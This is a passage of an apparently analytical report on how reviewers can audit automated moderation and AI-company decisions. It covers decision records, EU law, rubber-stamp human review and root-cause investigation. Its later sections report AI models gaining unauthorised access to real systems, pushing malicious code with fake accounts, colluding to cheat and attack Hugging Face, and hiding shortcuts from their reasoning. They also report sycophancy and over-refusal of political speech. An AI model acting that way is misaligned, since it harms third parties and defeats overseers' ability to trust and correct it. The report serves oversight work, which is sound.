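| Police cartoon | Software | A person judged the image, nobody judged this comment | Software | Probably a person, who upheld the removal |
| Disabled Instagram account | The journalist, through staff she knew | Internal experts | Meta staff | Unknown |
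| Report of AI-generated image | Another user | Nobody | A timer closed the report | Software |
| Belo | Software, according to Anthropic | Software and staff, according to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |

### What the decision record should contain

Meta reconstructed several of these decisions because the board asked about them. That gets harder as staff leave and software changes, so a company should store the facts when it makes the decision. A usable decision record would have these fields:

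- the trigger and its date;
- the rule applied, in the wording in force that day, with any internal guidance;
- the name and version of any software or model involved, and the instructions given to it if it was a language model;
- the score that the software produced and the threshold for action;
- links to earlier decisions on which this one relied, such as a bank entry or a strike;
- a code for each human reviewer, what that person could see, and which options the screen offered;
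- the time between opening the case and deciding it;
- the reason, recorded at the time, and whether a person or a program wrote it;
- the penalty, who or what chose it, and the result of any appeal.

Reviewers can use the score and threshold to detect a false explanation of a decision. Suppose a company's classifier scores accounts from 0 to 1, and its software automatically closes those at 0.95 or above and sends those between 0.80 and 0.95 to staff. An account that scored 0.96 should have been closed before any employee saw it, so if the company claims that its team reviewed the account first, it needs to explain the discrepancy. If a manager lowered the automatic threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 the week before the closure, that change is the human decision to examine.

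Reviewers can easily overlook the options on an employee's screen. An employee who can choose only "confirm" or "next case" cannot record that the software was wrong. If the system selects "confirm" in advance, the employee can approve a decision through a moment's inattention.

A reason for a decision that was written after a complaint may be an honest reconstruction, but it is weaker evidence than one written on the day of the decision. Identical wording across thousands of cases suggests a template, which may be harmless for spam accounts but would be worrying for the account of a business with 60 users.

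The software probably already produces the data for most of these fields, so recording them should take little extra work. Privacy is a stronger objection, because a full record may reveal what a user wrote. The company can store that content separately, with tighter access, and still keep the scores, times and versions.

### Where European law draws the line

Two European laws already distinguish between human and automated decisions, in different ways. One is the Digital Services Act, whose Article 17 applies to services that store information for their users. When a service removes content or closes an account for breaking its rules, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. In that statement, the service must give the facts and the rule it relied on and, where applicable, disclose any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision. The law separates detection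 from the decision, as the four steps do, but it does not require the service to disclose a score or the time an employee spent.

Online platforms also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission. The platforms themselves state on a form whether detection was automated and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. "Partially automated" could describe both an hour's investigation prompted by a classifier and a single click on a list of 500 accounts.

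This information can easily drop out of public reporting, as Meta's response to an older recommendation shows. After the Trump case, the board asked for figures on account restrictions that included the reason for each action and how Meta took it. Meta now classes the recommendation as complete and partly implemented, citing its European reports. In its update, Meta describes the reasons in those reports but does not mention how it took the actions.

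Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The right belongs to individuals, so Belo, as a company, could not use it, though an employee who lost a personal account might.

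The word "solely" appears to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that counts human involvement only if it is meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

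### Approval without real review

External reviewers can use staff working hours to check whether human review was possible. For example, a company might close 1,000,000 accounts in a month and claim that its team reviews its bans. If the team has 20 people who each review cases for 6.5 hours a day on 20 working days, it has 2,600 hours in total, or about nine seconds for each account.

Nine seconds may be enough to recognise an account that has sent the same advertisement 4,000 times, but not to read a long conversation, look up a rule and consider an innocent explanation. If the employees did click "confirm" a million times, these decisions were in practice mostly automated, since nobody judged the individual cases.

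The average can mislead, though. The same team could spend more than 15 minutes on each of 10,000 difficult cases and leave the other 990,000 to software. This would be a much better use of its time, but the claim that the team reviews the bans would be true of only 1% of them. A reviewer therefore needs the time spent on each case as well as the total.

Recorded times can overstate how long an employee spent reviewing a case. If an employee opens a case, goes to lunch and returns to click "confirm", the log will show a 50-minute review. Agreement rates are also ambiguous. If staff agree with the software 99.8% of the time, they may be approving its decisions without reading them, or the software may be very good.

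A small experiment can separate these explanations. The company takes some accounts that experts have found innocent, adds them to the normal queue with the software's usual flag, and counts how many staff approve for closure. It can also hide the software's verdict from some employees and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who see it. If the employees who see the verdict approve many more closures of innocent accounts, they are deferring to the software. An external reviewer should choose the test accounts, because a company could pick ones that are easy to spot.

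Reviewers need to know whether a person or an automated system decided so that a company can't present an automated decision as a human one, which would lead the reviewer to look for the error in the wrong place. Human decisions are not always better, and a person with nine seconds to decide may well do worse than a good classifier.

### Bans at AI companies

Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. Spending one minute on each would have taken 190,000 hours, the work of about 240 full-time reviewers on the schedule in the example. Unless Anthropic has a team of roughly that size, its software must have made most of these decisions alone, or people must have approved many of them in seconds.

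That may be reasonable for most of the accounts. Some probably belonged to spammers who register in bulk, and others may have broken the rule against unsupported locations, which is fairly mechanical to apply. It would be less reasonable for an established business. So a reviewer of the Belo closure should ask how many other customers received the sentence about the team's review that month, and compare that number with the hours the team worked.

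Reviewing appeals is much more manageable. Spending ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals from the same six months would take about 66,000 hours, or 85 full-time reviewers. A large AI company could afford this, though the expense is substantial, so SMEX's demand for one human review per user seems more realistic than it might at first. The Oversight Board's narrower priority for borderline cases would be cheaper, but somebody has to decide which cases are borderline. If software does that, its most confident mistakes may never reach a person.

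Language models are making it harder to tell human and automated decisions apart. Meta claims that the more advanced AI models it is adopting for moderation work in 98% of the languages people speak online. The Oversight Board sees possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. But its co-chairs worry about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms", and want regular audits of how the models perform.

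An older classifier produces little more than a score, which nobody would mistake for an employee's work. A language model can read a whole conversation, cite the rule and write a sensible paragraph about why the account should close, which may look just like a careful human review in the company's files. The decision is still automated if no person judged the case. The decision record should therefore show whether a person or a model wrote the reason. It should also include the model's instructions, because changing one sentence in them could alter thousands of decisions overnight, much as adding an entry to a matching bank does.

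### AI-led work inside the laboratory

People and software also share the work of building new models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so a reviewer would want people to rate a sample of the same tasks.

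"Led" also needs a definition, because Claude could carry out nearly all of an experiment while people made every important choice, or it could write very little code and still set the direction by choosing which experiments to run. A reviewer could adapt the four steps to ask who proposed a piece of work, who judged it worth doing, who carried it out and who checked the result.

Approval without real review could become a serious problem when engineers check AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's systems as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while engineers directed and reviewed. Anthropic warns that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But to review every line as carefully as in 2024, an engineer would have to read eight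 times as much code. Engineers may have more time to read because they type less, and other software may do part of the checking. If these don't make up the difference, engineers must be reading faster or reading less. External reviewers could not tell which from the usual record of who approved a change, because it doesn't show how carefully the approver read the code.

Anthropic let METR, an outside group that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, study the related question of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

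METR interviewed about 15 employees. According to its report, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it also received internal data that outsiders almost never see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for different types of training, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds staffing data and employee surveys to the list, but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

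METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

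METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not the share of research that AI performs. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, assuming the effects simply add, and AI would account for 40% of the total. Anthropic's 26% estimates how much of the work Claude led, which is different from both. Claude could speed up research considerably while people led most of it.

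Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR's estimate is still much better evidence than Anthropic's own rating of Claude's share, because METR chose the analysis and published the results that pointed the other way.

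But METR was studying the speed of research, and its published estimates cannot show whether a person or a model made a particular decision. A reviewer could ask for a decision record for each of a random sample of recent experiments and code changes. Each record should show who or what proposed the work, which results the proposal relied on, who approved it, how long they spent on it and how often they had turned down similar proposals. For a large training run, the reviewer should also interview the person who approved it. Someone who really judged the proposal should be able to describe the alternatives and the main reason for hesitating.

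The most important decision may be whether the company's research has become dangerously fast. Anthropic's safety framework sets an early warning threshold for this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that, on her reading, Anthropic has already passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

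In its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also found that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research. These disputes are about a judgement that somebody at Anthropic has to make and defend. If ratings by Claude feed into that judgement, it is a mixed decision, and the reviewer should see what the people responsible had concluded from the rest of the evidence before seeing the ratings.

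## Finding out why an error occurred

Even a complete decision record may not show why a decision was wrong. If Anthropic's record confirmed that an employee had reviewed Belo's case, an outside reviewer still would not know whether the employee misread the evidence, followed a bad instruction or never saw the conversations that would have cleared Belo.

The cause of an error is the fault without which the error would not have happened. A reviewer can look for it in five steps:

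1. Establish the correct outcome under the rules in force that day. A reversal by the company is evidence of an error but not proof, since companies sometimes restore an account just to end bad publicity.
2. Rebuild the sequence of events from logs, messages and interviews. Start well before the decision and mark every change to a rule, tool or model along the way.
3. List the possible causes, preferably before reading the company's explanation.
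4. Test each possible cause by asking whether the error would have happened without it.
5. Find out how many other cases share the cause.

The fourth step takes the most work, and the right test depends on the suspected cause.

| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The rule | Have experts apply it exactly as written and see whether they reach the same wrong result |
| An instruction to staff | Give the case to employees who have a corrected instruction |
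| A tool, such as a filter | Rerun the case with the tool off, or with its previous version |
| Human judgement | Give the case to several other employees without showing them the first verdict |
| The model | Run the same input many times through this model and the previous one |
| Training | Compare checkpoints, or repeat a smaller training run without the suspected change |
| Commercial pressure | Compare similar decisions made with and without a deadline or sales target, and read the drafts and messages |

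Errors often have more than one cause, and removing any of them would have prevented the error. Reviewers can more easily go wrong when each cause was enough to produce the error by itself. For example, a fraud filter might wrongly close an account on the same day that a faulty rule closes every account in the holder's city. Removing only the filter or only the rule would not have kept the account open, so a reviewer who tests them one at a time will clear both. The reviewer also needs to test what happens when both are removed.

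### The guidance that Facebook lost

In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan and invited people to discuss ending his solitary confinement. Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, has been in prison in Turkey since 1999. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Facebook's software flagged the post and a moderator removed it as support for a dangerous individual. When the user appealed, Facebook said it could not review the appeal because of the pandemic, but a second moderator did review it and agreed with the first.

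The error stemmed from missing guidance, though it would have been natural to blame the two moderators. In 2017 Facebook had written guidance that allowed people to discuss the prison conditions of people on its list of dangerous individuals, partly because of international concern about Öcalan. Facebook failed to transfer this guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. A copy remained in a training annex, but it was hard to find, and Facebook acknowledged that the reviewer in this case did not have access to it.

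Facebook found the guidance in 2021 while preparing its explanation for the board. It had never made the guidance public, so the board could hardly have asked for it. Facebook seems to have found it more because it had to justify the removal to an outsider than because of any particular question.

The loss of the guidance passes the test in step four, because once Facebook applied the guidance, it concluded that the post was clearly allowed and restored it. The board found a second cause. It thought Facebook should have left the post up even without the guidance, since the user had not endorsed violence. Facebook's public rule banned "support" for dangerous individuals but did not define the word until June 2021.

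The two causes need different repairs. Restoring the guidance protects posts about prison conditions, but the vague rule could still lead Facebook to remove a post about the torture of a listed person outside prison. The board therefore recommended restoring the guidance and explaining what "support" excludes. By late June, more than two months after restoring the post, Facebook had still not returned the guidance to its moderators. Engadget reported in *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago* that Facebook did so only after the board's decision.

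Facebook did not complete the fifth step. It told the board that it was "not technically feasible" to determine how many posts it had removed while moderators lacked the guidance. An exact count may well have been impossible, but Facebook could probably have made an estimate if it still had the removed posts. It could have given moderators who had the guidance a random sample of 1,000 posts removed for supporting dangerous individuals. If 30 turned out to be allowed, the true share of wrongful removals would be roughly 2% to 4%, which would mean 10,000 to 20,000 out of 500,000 removals.

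The mistake may also have spread to Facebook's software, which learns from moderators' past decisions. The board asked Facebook to check its classifiers and take these wrongful removals out of their training data. The board's co-chairs later gave this as one reason moderation can appear politically biased. According to Aswad and colleagues, the systems can learn the wrong lessons from repeated mistakes, and outdated rules and too little investment in languages also contribute. A reviewer who restores a rule should therefore ask which models were trained on decisions made without it.

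### Explaining one error and measuring an error rate

The Öcalan case explains one wrongful removal well but gives very little idea of how often Facebook made such mistakes. A reviewer needs to know almost everything about a case to explain one error, but can measure an error rate by knowing a little about each of many cases. Measuring the rate requires a random sample of all decisions of that kind, the total number of decisions, and someone independent to establish the correct outcome in each sampled case.

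Complaints and the cases on the board's shortlist are not typical of all decisions, so they cannot replace the random sample. The only errors a sample of bans can reveal are wrongful bans. To find out how often a company fails to close an account it should have closed, the reviewer has to sample the accounts it left open.

The board asked Facebook for error rates. Facebook replied that it did not collect them for individual rules within its policy on dangerous individuals, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. It had separate error rates for moderators and for automation, but refused to share them, saying the board did not reasonably need them. They might have been useful, because a rise in moderators' mistakes after the change of system in 2018 would have suggested that the lost guidance affected many posts.

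A reviewer cannot tell from an error rate why the errors occurred. Two AI companies might each make mistakes in 3% of their account bans, one because of a single bad filter setting that an engineer could fix in an afternoon, and the other because of hundreds of unrelated misjudgements by tired staff. A reviewer who had only the percentage would give both companies the same advice.

### When nobody writes down a reason

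Facebook could explain the Öcalan removal because it found a missing document. An error of judgement may leave no such evidence. In 2022 the board decided a case about an Urdu-language newspaper in India, which had reported on Facebook that the Taliban would reopen schools for girls. Two reviewers decided that the report broke the rule against praising dangerous organisations. Meta reversed their decision after the board selected the case, but could not explain why both reviewers had got it wrong, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons.

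The reviewers may have read Urdu badly, believed that any neutral mention of the Taliban counted as praise, or clicked without reading. Without their reasons, any recommendation about their work would be based on a guess.

If employees took 20 seconds to write a reason for every decision, a million decisions would require more than 5,500 extra hours of work. A company could instead ask for reasons in a random 1% of cases, and whenever an employee closes an established account or overrules the software. Employees should not know in advance which cases will be sampled, or they may read those more carefully than the rest.

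A written reason gives the reviewer a claim to test. If an employee writes that an account sent the same message to 300 strangers, the reviewer can check whether it did. The written reason can still be wrong, since people sometimes decide quickly and find a justification afterwards.

### What companies have explained about their own errors

AI companies have published several detailed accounts of their own errors, and these show how much of the necessary evidence only insiders have.

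In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon shared examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the error in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It thought a new training reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

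At least two faults pass the test. The model would probably have flattered less without the change in training, and the public would not have received it if OpenAI had acted on its testers' doubts. Commercial pressure may be another, since OpenAI used user approval to help train the model and to help justify the launch. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce the flattery. A reviewer would want to see a version of the model trained without the user ratings.

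In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening the model at busy times. Anthropic denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and traced the problem to three overlapping faults. It had sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on other servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A code change had also exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but reached 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic.

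Because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms, the complaints seemed inconsistent. An outsider could have shown that the answers had got worse, but would have needed the server settings and the history of code changes for those weeks to rule out the suspicion about saving money.

Two more accounts followed in 2026, both about models that attacked real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit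 of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning (arguing towards a convenient conclusion). A correct network setting would have kept the models from reaching anyone, and better models might have done no damage even with the wrong setting.

Anthropic's search for similar cases illustrates the fifth step. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. This search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered them only while assembling material for METR, the outside group that had also studied its research speed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other cases as serious. As with Facebook's lost guidance, preparing material for an outsider revealed something the company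 had overlooked.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation of an incident at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group. Around 1,200 AI agents in separate test environments used a message board to help one another cheat on a task, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board, well before the company began its broader investigation in July. A timeline that began with the attack would have left out this earlier chance to prevent it.

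OpenAI also published its own report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that this report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. Without such material, readers have to accept the causes the company names.

| Error | What outsiders could see | What only insiders had |
|---|---|---|
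| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattering answers and when they began | The new reward, trial results, testers' doubts and reasons for the launch |
| Worse answers from Claude, 2025 | Poor answers and stray characters | Routing logs, server settings and dated code changes |
| Claude's unauthorised access, 2026 | At most, traces on the systems it entered | Test transcripts, instructions to the model and network settings |
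| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | The attack | The agents' messages and reasoning, and the warning in May |

Outsiders can sometimes find a cause without the company's help. On Terminal-Bench, a test of how well models carry out command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. The nonprofit Transluce reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 points (*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent*, 2026). The newer model ran out of time on 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one was ahead by 7 points.

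This makes the time limit a likely cause, but the newer model might have failed the excluded tasks even with unlimited time. Rerunning both models with a much longer limit would be a better check, and outsiders could do it themselves because they have access to the test and both models.

Outsiders may not even know whom to ask about events on the open internet. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a case from October 2026 in which AI agents seemed to be searching historical newspapers through an unrelated website. Transluce listed the model and its operator as unknown.

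### Google's misplaced penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an error at Google that a reviewer could easily have mistaken for an improvement. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google penalised such shortcuts, but in one training run it accidentally also applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought.

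A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training rewards whichever works, and a model that takes the shortcut without mentioning it may also keep the good grade.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

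Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in every 1,000 tasks at the start, and that the number then rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions. Google's percentages would then give the following figures:

| Shortcuts per 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts than before and hiding four times as many, but a reviewer could wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it had improved. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would see a fall of 61% and might credit Google with an improvement. Reading the reasoning carefully and counting every shortcut mentioned would show a fall from 89 to 80, which still looks like a modest improvement.

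To correct this impression, the reviewer would need several records from training:

- the settings of the penalty, showing which parts of the model's output it covered and when;
- the solutions from different stages of training, so that someone can look for shortcuts without relying on the reasoning;
- checkpoints from before and after the penalty, to run on the same tasks;
- results from a similar training run without the penalty on reasoning.

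Google had a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is the comparison required in step four, and it is good evidence that the misplaced penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. It does not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, since models may find more shortcuts as training goes on even without the penalty. A reviewer should also ask how many shortcuts the model took in the comparison run.

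The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. But a company could make the same mistake in a large run, and the mistake would be hard to notice in a finished model whose reasoning showed no obvious problems. Dragan and Popa use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A reviewer can check whether a company follows such a policy by reading the graders' settings, without interpreting the model's reasoning.

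### Testing why a model attacked real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has carried out one of the most thorough outside investigations of a model's error, which occurred in AISI's own tests. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it.

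During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated "personas". This suggests that the model simply lacked information and would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules.

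After about four such additions of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued with the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. Missing information therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

An explicit instruction made more difference. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly lower than before. A clearer instruction would probably have prevented the attack in most runs, though relying on it would be unwise.

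Järviniemi and colleagues also read the model's justifications. Mythos 5 often noted that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the developer must be an AI, but a human developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the developer was simulated, and none that the developer was real. Ordinary carelessness would probably produce some mistakes in both directions, so this supports the explanation that the model was looking for a reason to continue.

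Other models had similar problems to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that AISI tested this way frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The share of attacks in which a model had reasoned about harm at all ranged from 11% to 57%. These experiments depend on the models treating the simulation as real, so AISI left out GPT-6 Astra, which recognised simulations too often.

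AISI had full access to the models' reasoning and worked closely with Anthropic, but it could not find out what in the training had caused this behaviour. It suspected that Mythos 5's safety training worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Checking this would have required detailed information about the training, which evaluators do not usually have.

AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models do better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. In AISI's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in a safety test. If awareness is the cause, the model might behave worse with customers. One way to find out would be to make the scenarios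 more realistic until Opus 5.5 rarely suspects a test, and then check whether it still refuses to attack.

### When the company does not know

An AI company may truthfully say that it does not understand why its model behaved wrongly, because it can know every step of its training procedure and still not know which step produced a particular habit. This is rarely a good excuse for errors in rules, servers or staff instructions.

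Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research made a similar point in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). They write that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of why traits become more or less common during training, and they propose a way to measure the pressures involved. If the method works well, companies may be able to give much better answers in a few years, but reviewers cannot expect such answers now.

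Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive faults that it has not discovered. Considering only how the models were trained, however, the report calls it just "somewhat unlikely" that they have unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic is more confident overall partly because it has tested the finished models and has experience with earlier ones.

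Asking a model why it made an error does not reliably reveal the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. For R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the figure was 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total and worked out the last digit in parallel, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

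The Mythos 5 experiments show that this problem persists in much more capable models, where the stakes are higher. Some models can also shape their reasoning on request. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test for it did not exist yet. A model's explanation is still useful as a list of possible causes, but each cause needs testing, as it would if an employee had suggested it.

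None of this excuses a company from answering. Even when it does not know the cause, it can tell the reviewer what it knows, what it has tested and what it has changed. For an error in a model, that would include:

- when somebody first noticed the behaviour, who it was, and what the company did next;
- the possible causes it considered, including those it has not been able to rule out;
- the tests it ran on each, with the number of samples and any results that contradicted its preferred explanation;
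- every change it made in response, and what happened when it repeated the original case afterwards.

Reviewers can use these questions to tell honest uncertainty from a lack of effort. A company that compared four checkpoints, retrained a small model without the suspect data and still found no cause has given a useful answer, while one that only asked the model to explain the error has barely investigated.

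In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any large training run of this type. Its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents, and a reviewer could ask for those investigations by name. OpenAI has also tested a repair by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

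That is good evidence that the safeguards had improved, but it does not show that OpenAI had found out why the model misbehaved. The model was still attempting such actions, and the safeguards were stopping more of them. A reviewer should record the repair as a containment measure and the cause as unresolved, because the next model the company trains may have the same fault and be better at getting around the safeguards.

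A reviewer can often recommend a precaution before the cause of an error is known. AISI does not know what in Mythos 5's training led the model to attack a developer, but the attack could not have reached anyone without internet access. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its security tests.

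## Choosing how much access to ask for

AISI had access to Mythos 5 and its reasoning, but not to the details of its training. Other reviewers read a company's documents but never get to run the model. Reviewers usually have to agree on access before they know what they will find, so it helps to know which questions they can answer with each kind of access.

| Access | What a reviewer can find out | What stays unknown |
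|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the product responds to a given request | Why it responds that way |
| Version with safeguards removed | What the model is able to do, and whether the model or a filter refuses | Whether the safeguards run everywhere they should |
| Chain of thought | Whether the model mentioned a rule, a harm or a suspicion that it was in a test | Whether it wrote down everything that affected its answer |
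| Weights and checkpoints | When a habit appeared in training, and whether the model has dormant dangerous abilities | Who chose the training method, and why |
| Documents and training data | What staff knew, intended and approved | Whether the systems work as the documents describe |
| Internal systems | Whether monitoring, filters and permissions work in daily use | Anything the company never recorded |

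Companies generally grant the access at the top of the table more readily than the access at the bottom, but a reviewer can have one kind without the kinds above it. For example, a reviewer could have a full copy of a model's weights without being able to read any emails from the people who trained it, or have all the emails without being able to test the model.

### Testing the public product

The Oversight Board has tried the shallowest kind of access. In July 2026 it published a study of ten AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the board asked the models for help with political criticism, such as protest materials and satire. It then compared the responses for governments with permissive speech laws and governments with restrictive ones.

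The models were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments and that they should not protest against the restrictive ones. Both differences were statistically significant. When models declined, they often cited local laws, although the board had sent its requests from Australia, where no such laws exist. Co-chair Paolo Carozza told Engadget that this looked like "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders".

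This is good evidence of how the models behave, and the board needed no one's permission to collect it. Meta funds the board and one of its Llama models was in the test, but Meta had no role in the research. The board could also compare several companies' models on the same questions, which an evaluator embedded at a single company could not do.

But the board could not establish the companies' reasons. The models may have learned caution from text written under censorship. The graders who shaped the models' behaviour may have been told to respect local law. A government may have asked a company for restrictions, or a separate filter may have blocked certain names. A model may also have refused in order to protect the user, assuming that someone who wants a leaflet against a harsh government lives under it and could go to prison for the leaflet. Any of these could produce much the same refusal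 in Australia, but a clumsy attempt to protect users calls for a very different response than a secret deal with a government does.

The board recommended that AI companies disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output. The board would have needed this information, among other evidence, to explain its own results, and it has no formal way to make the companies provide it.

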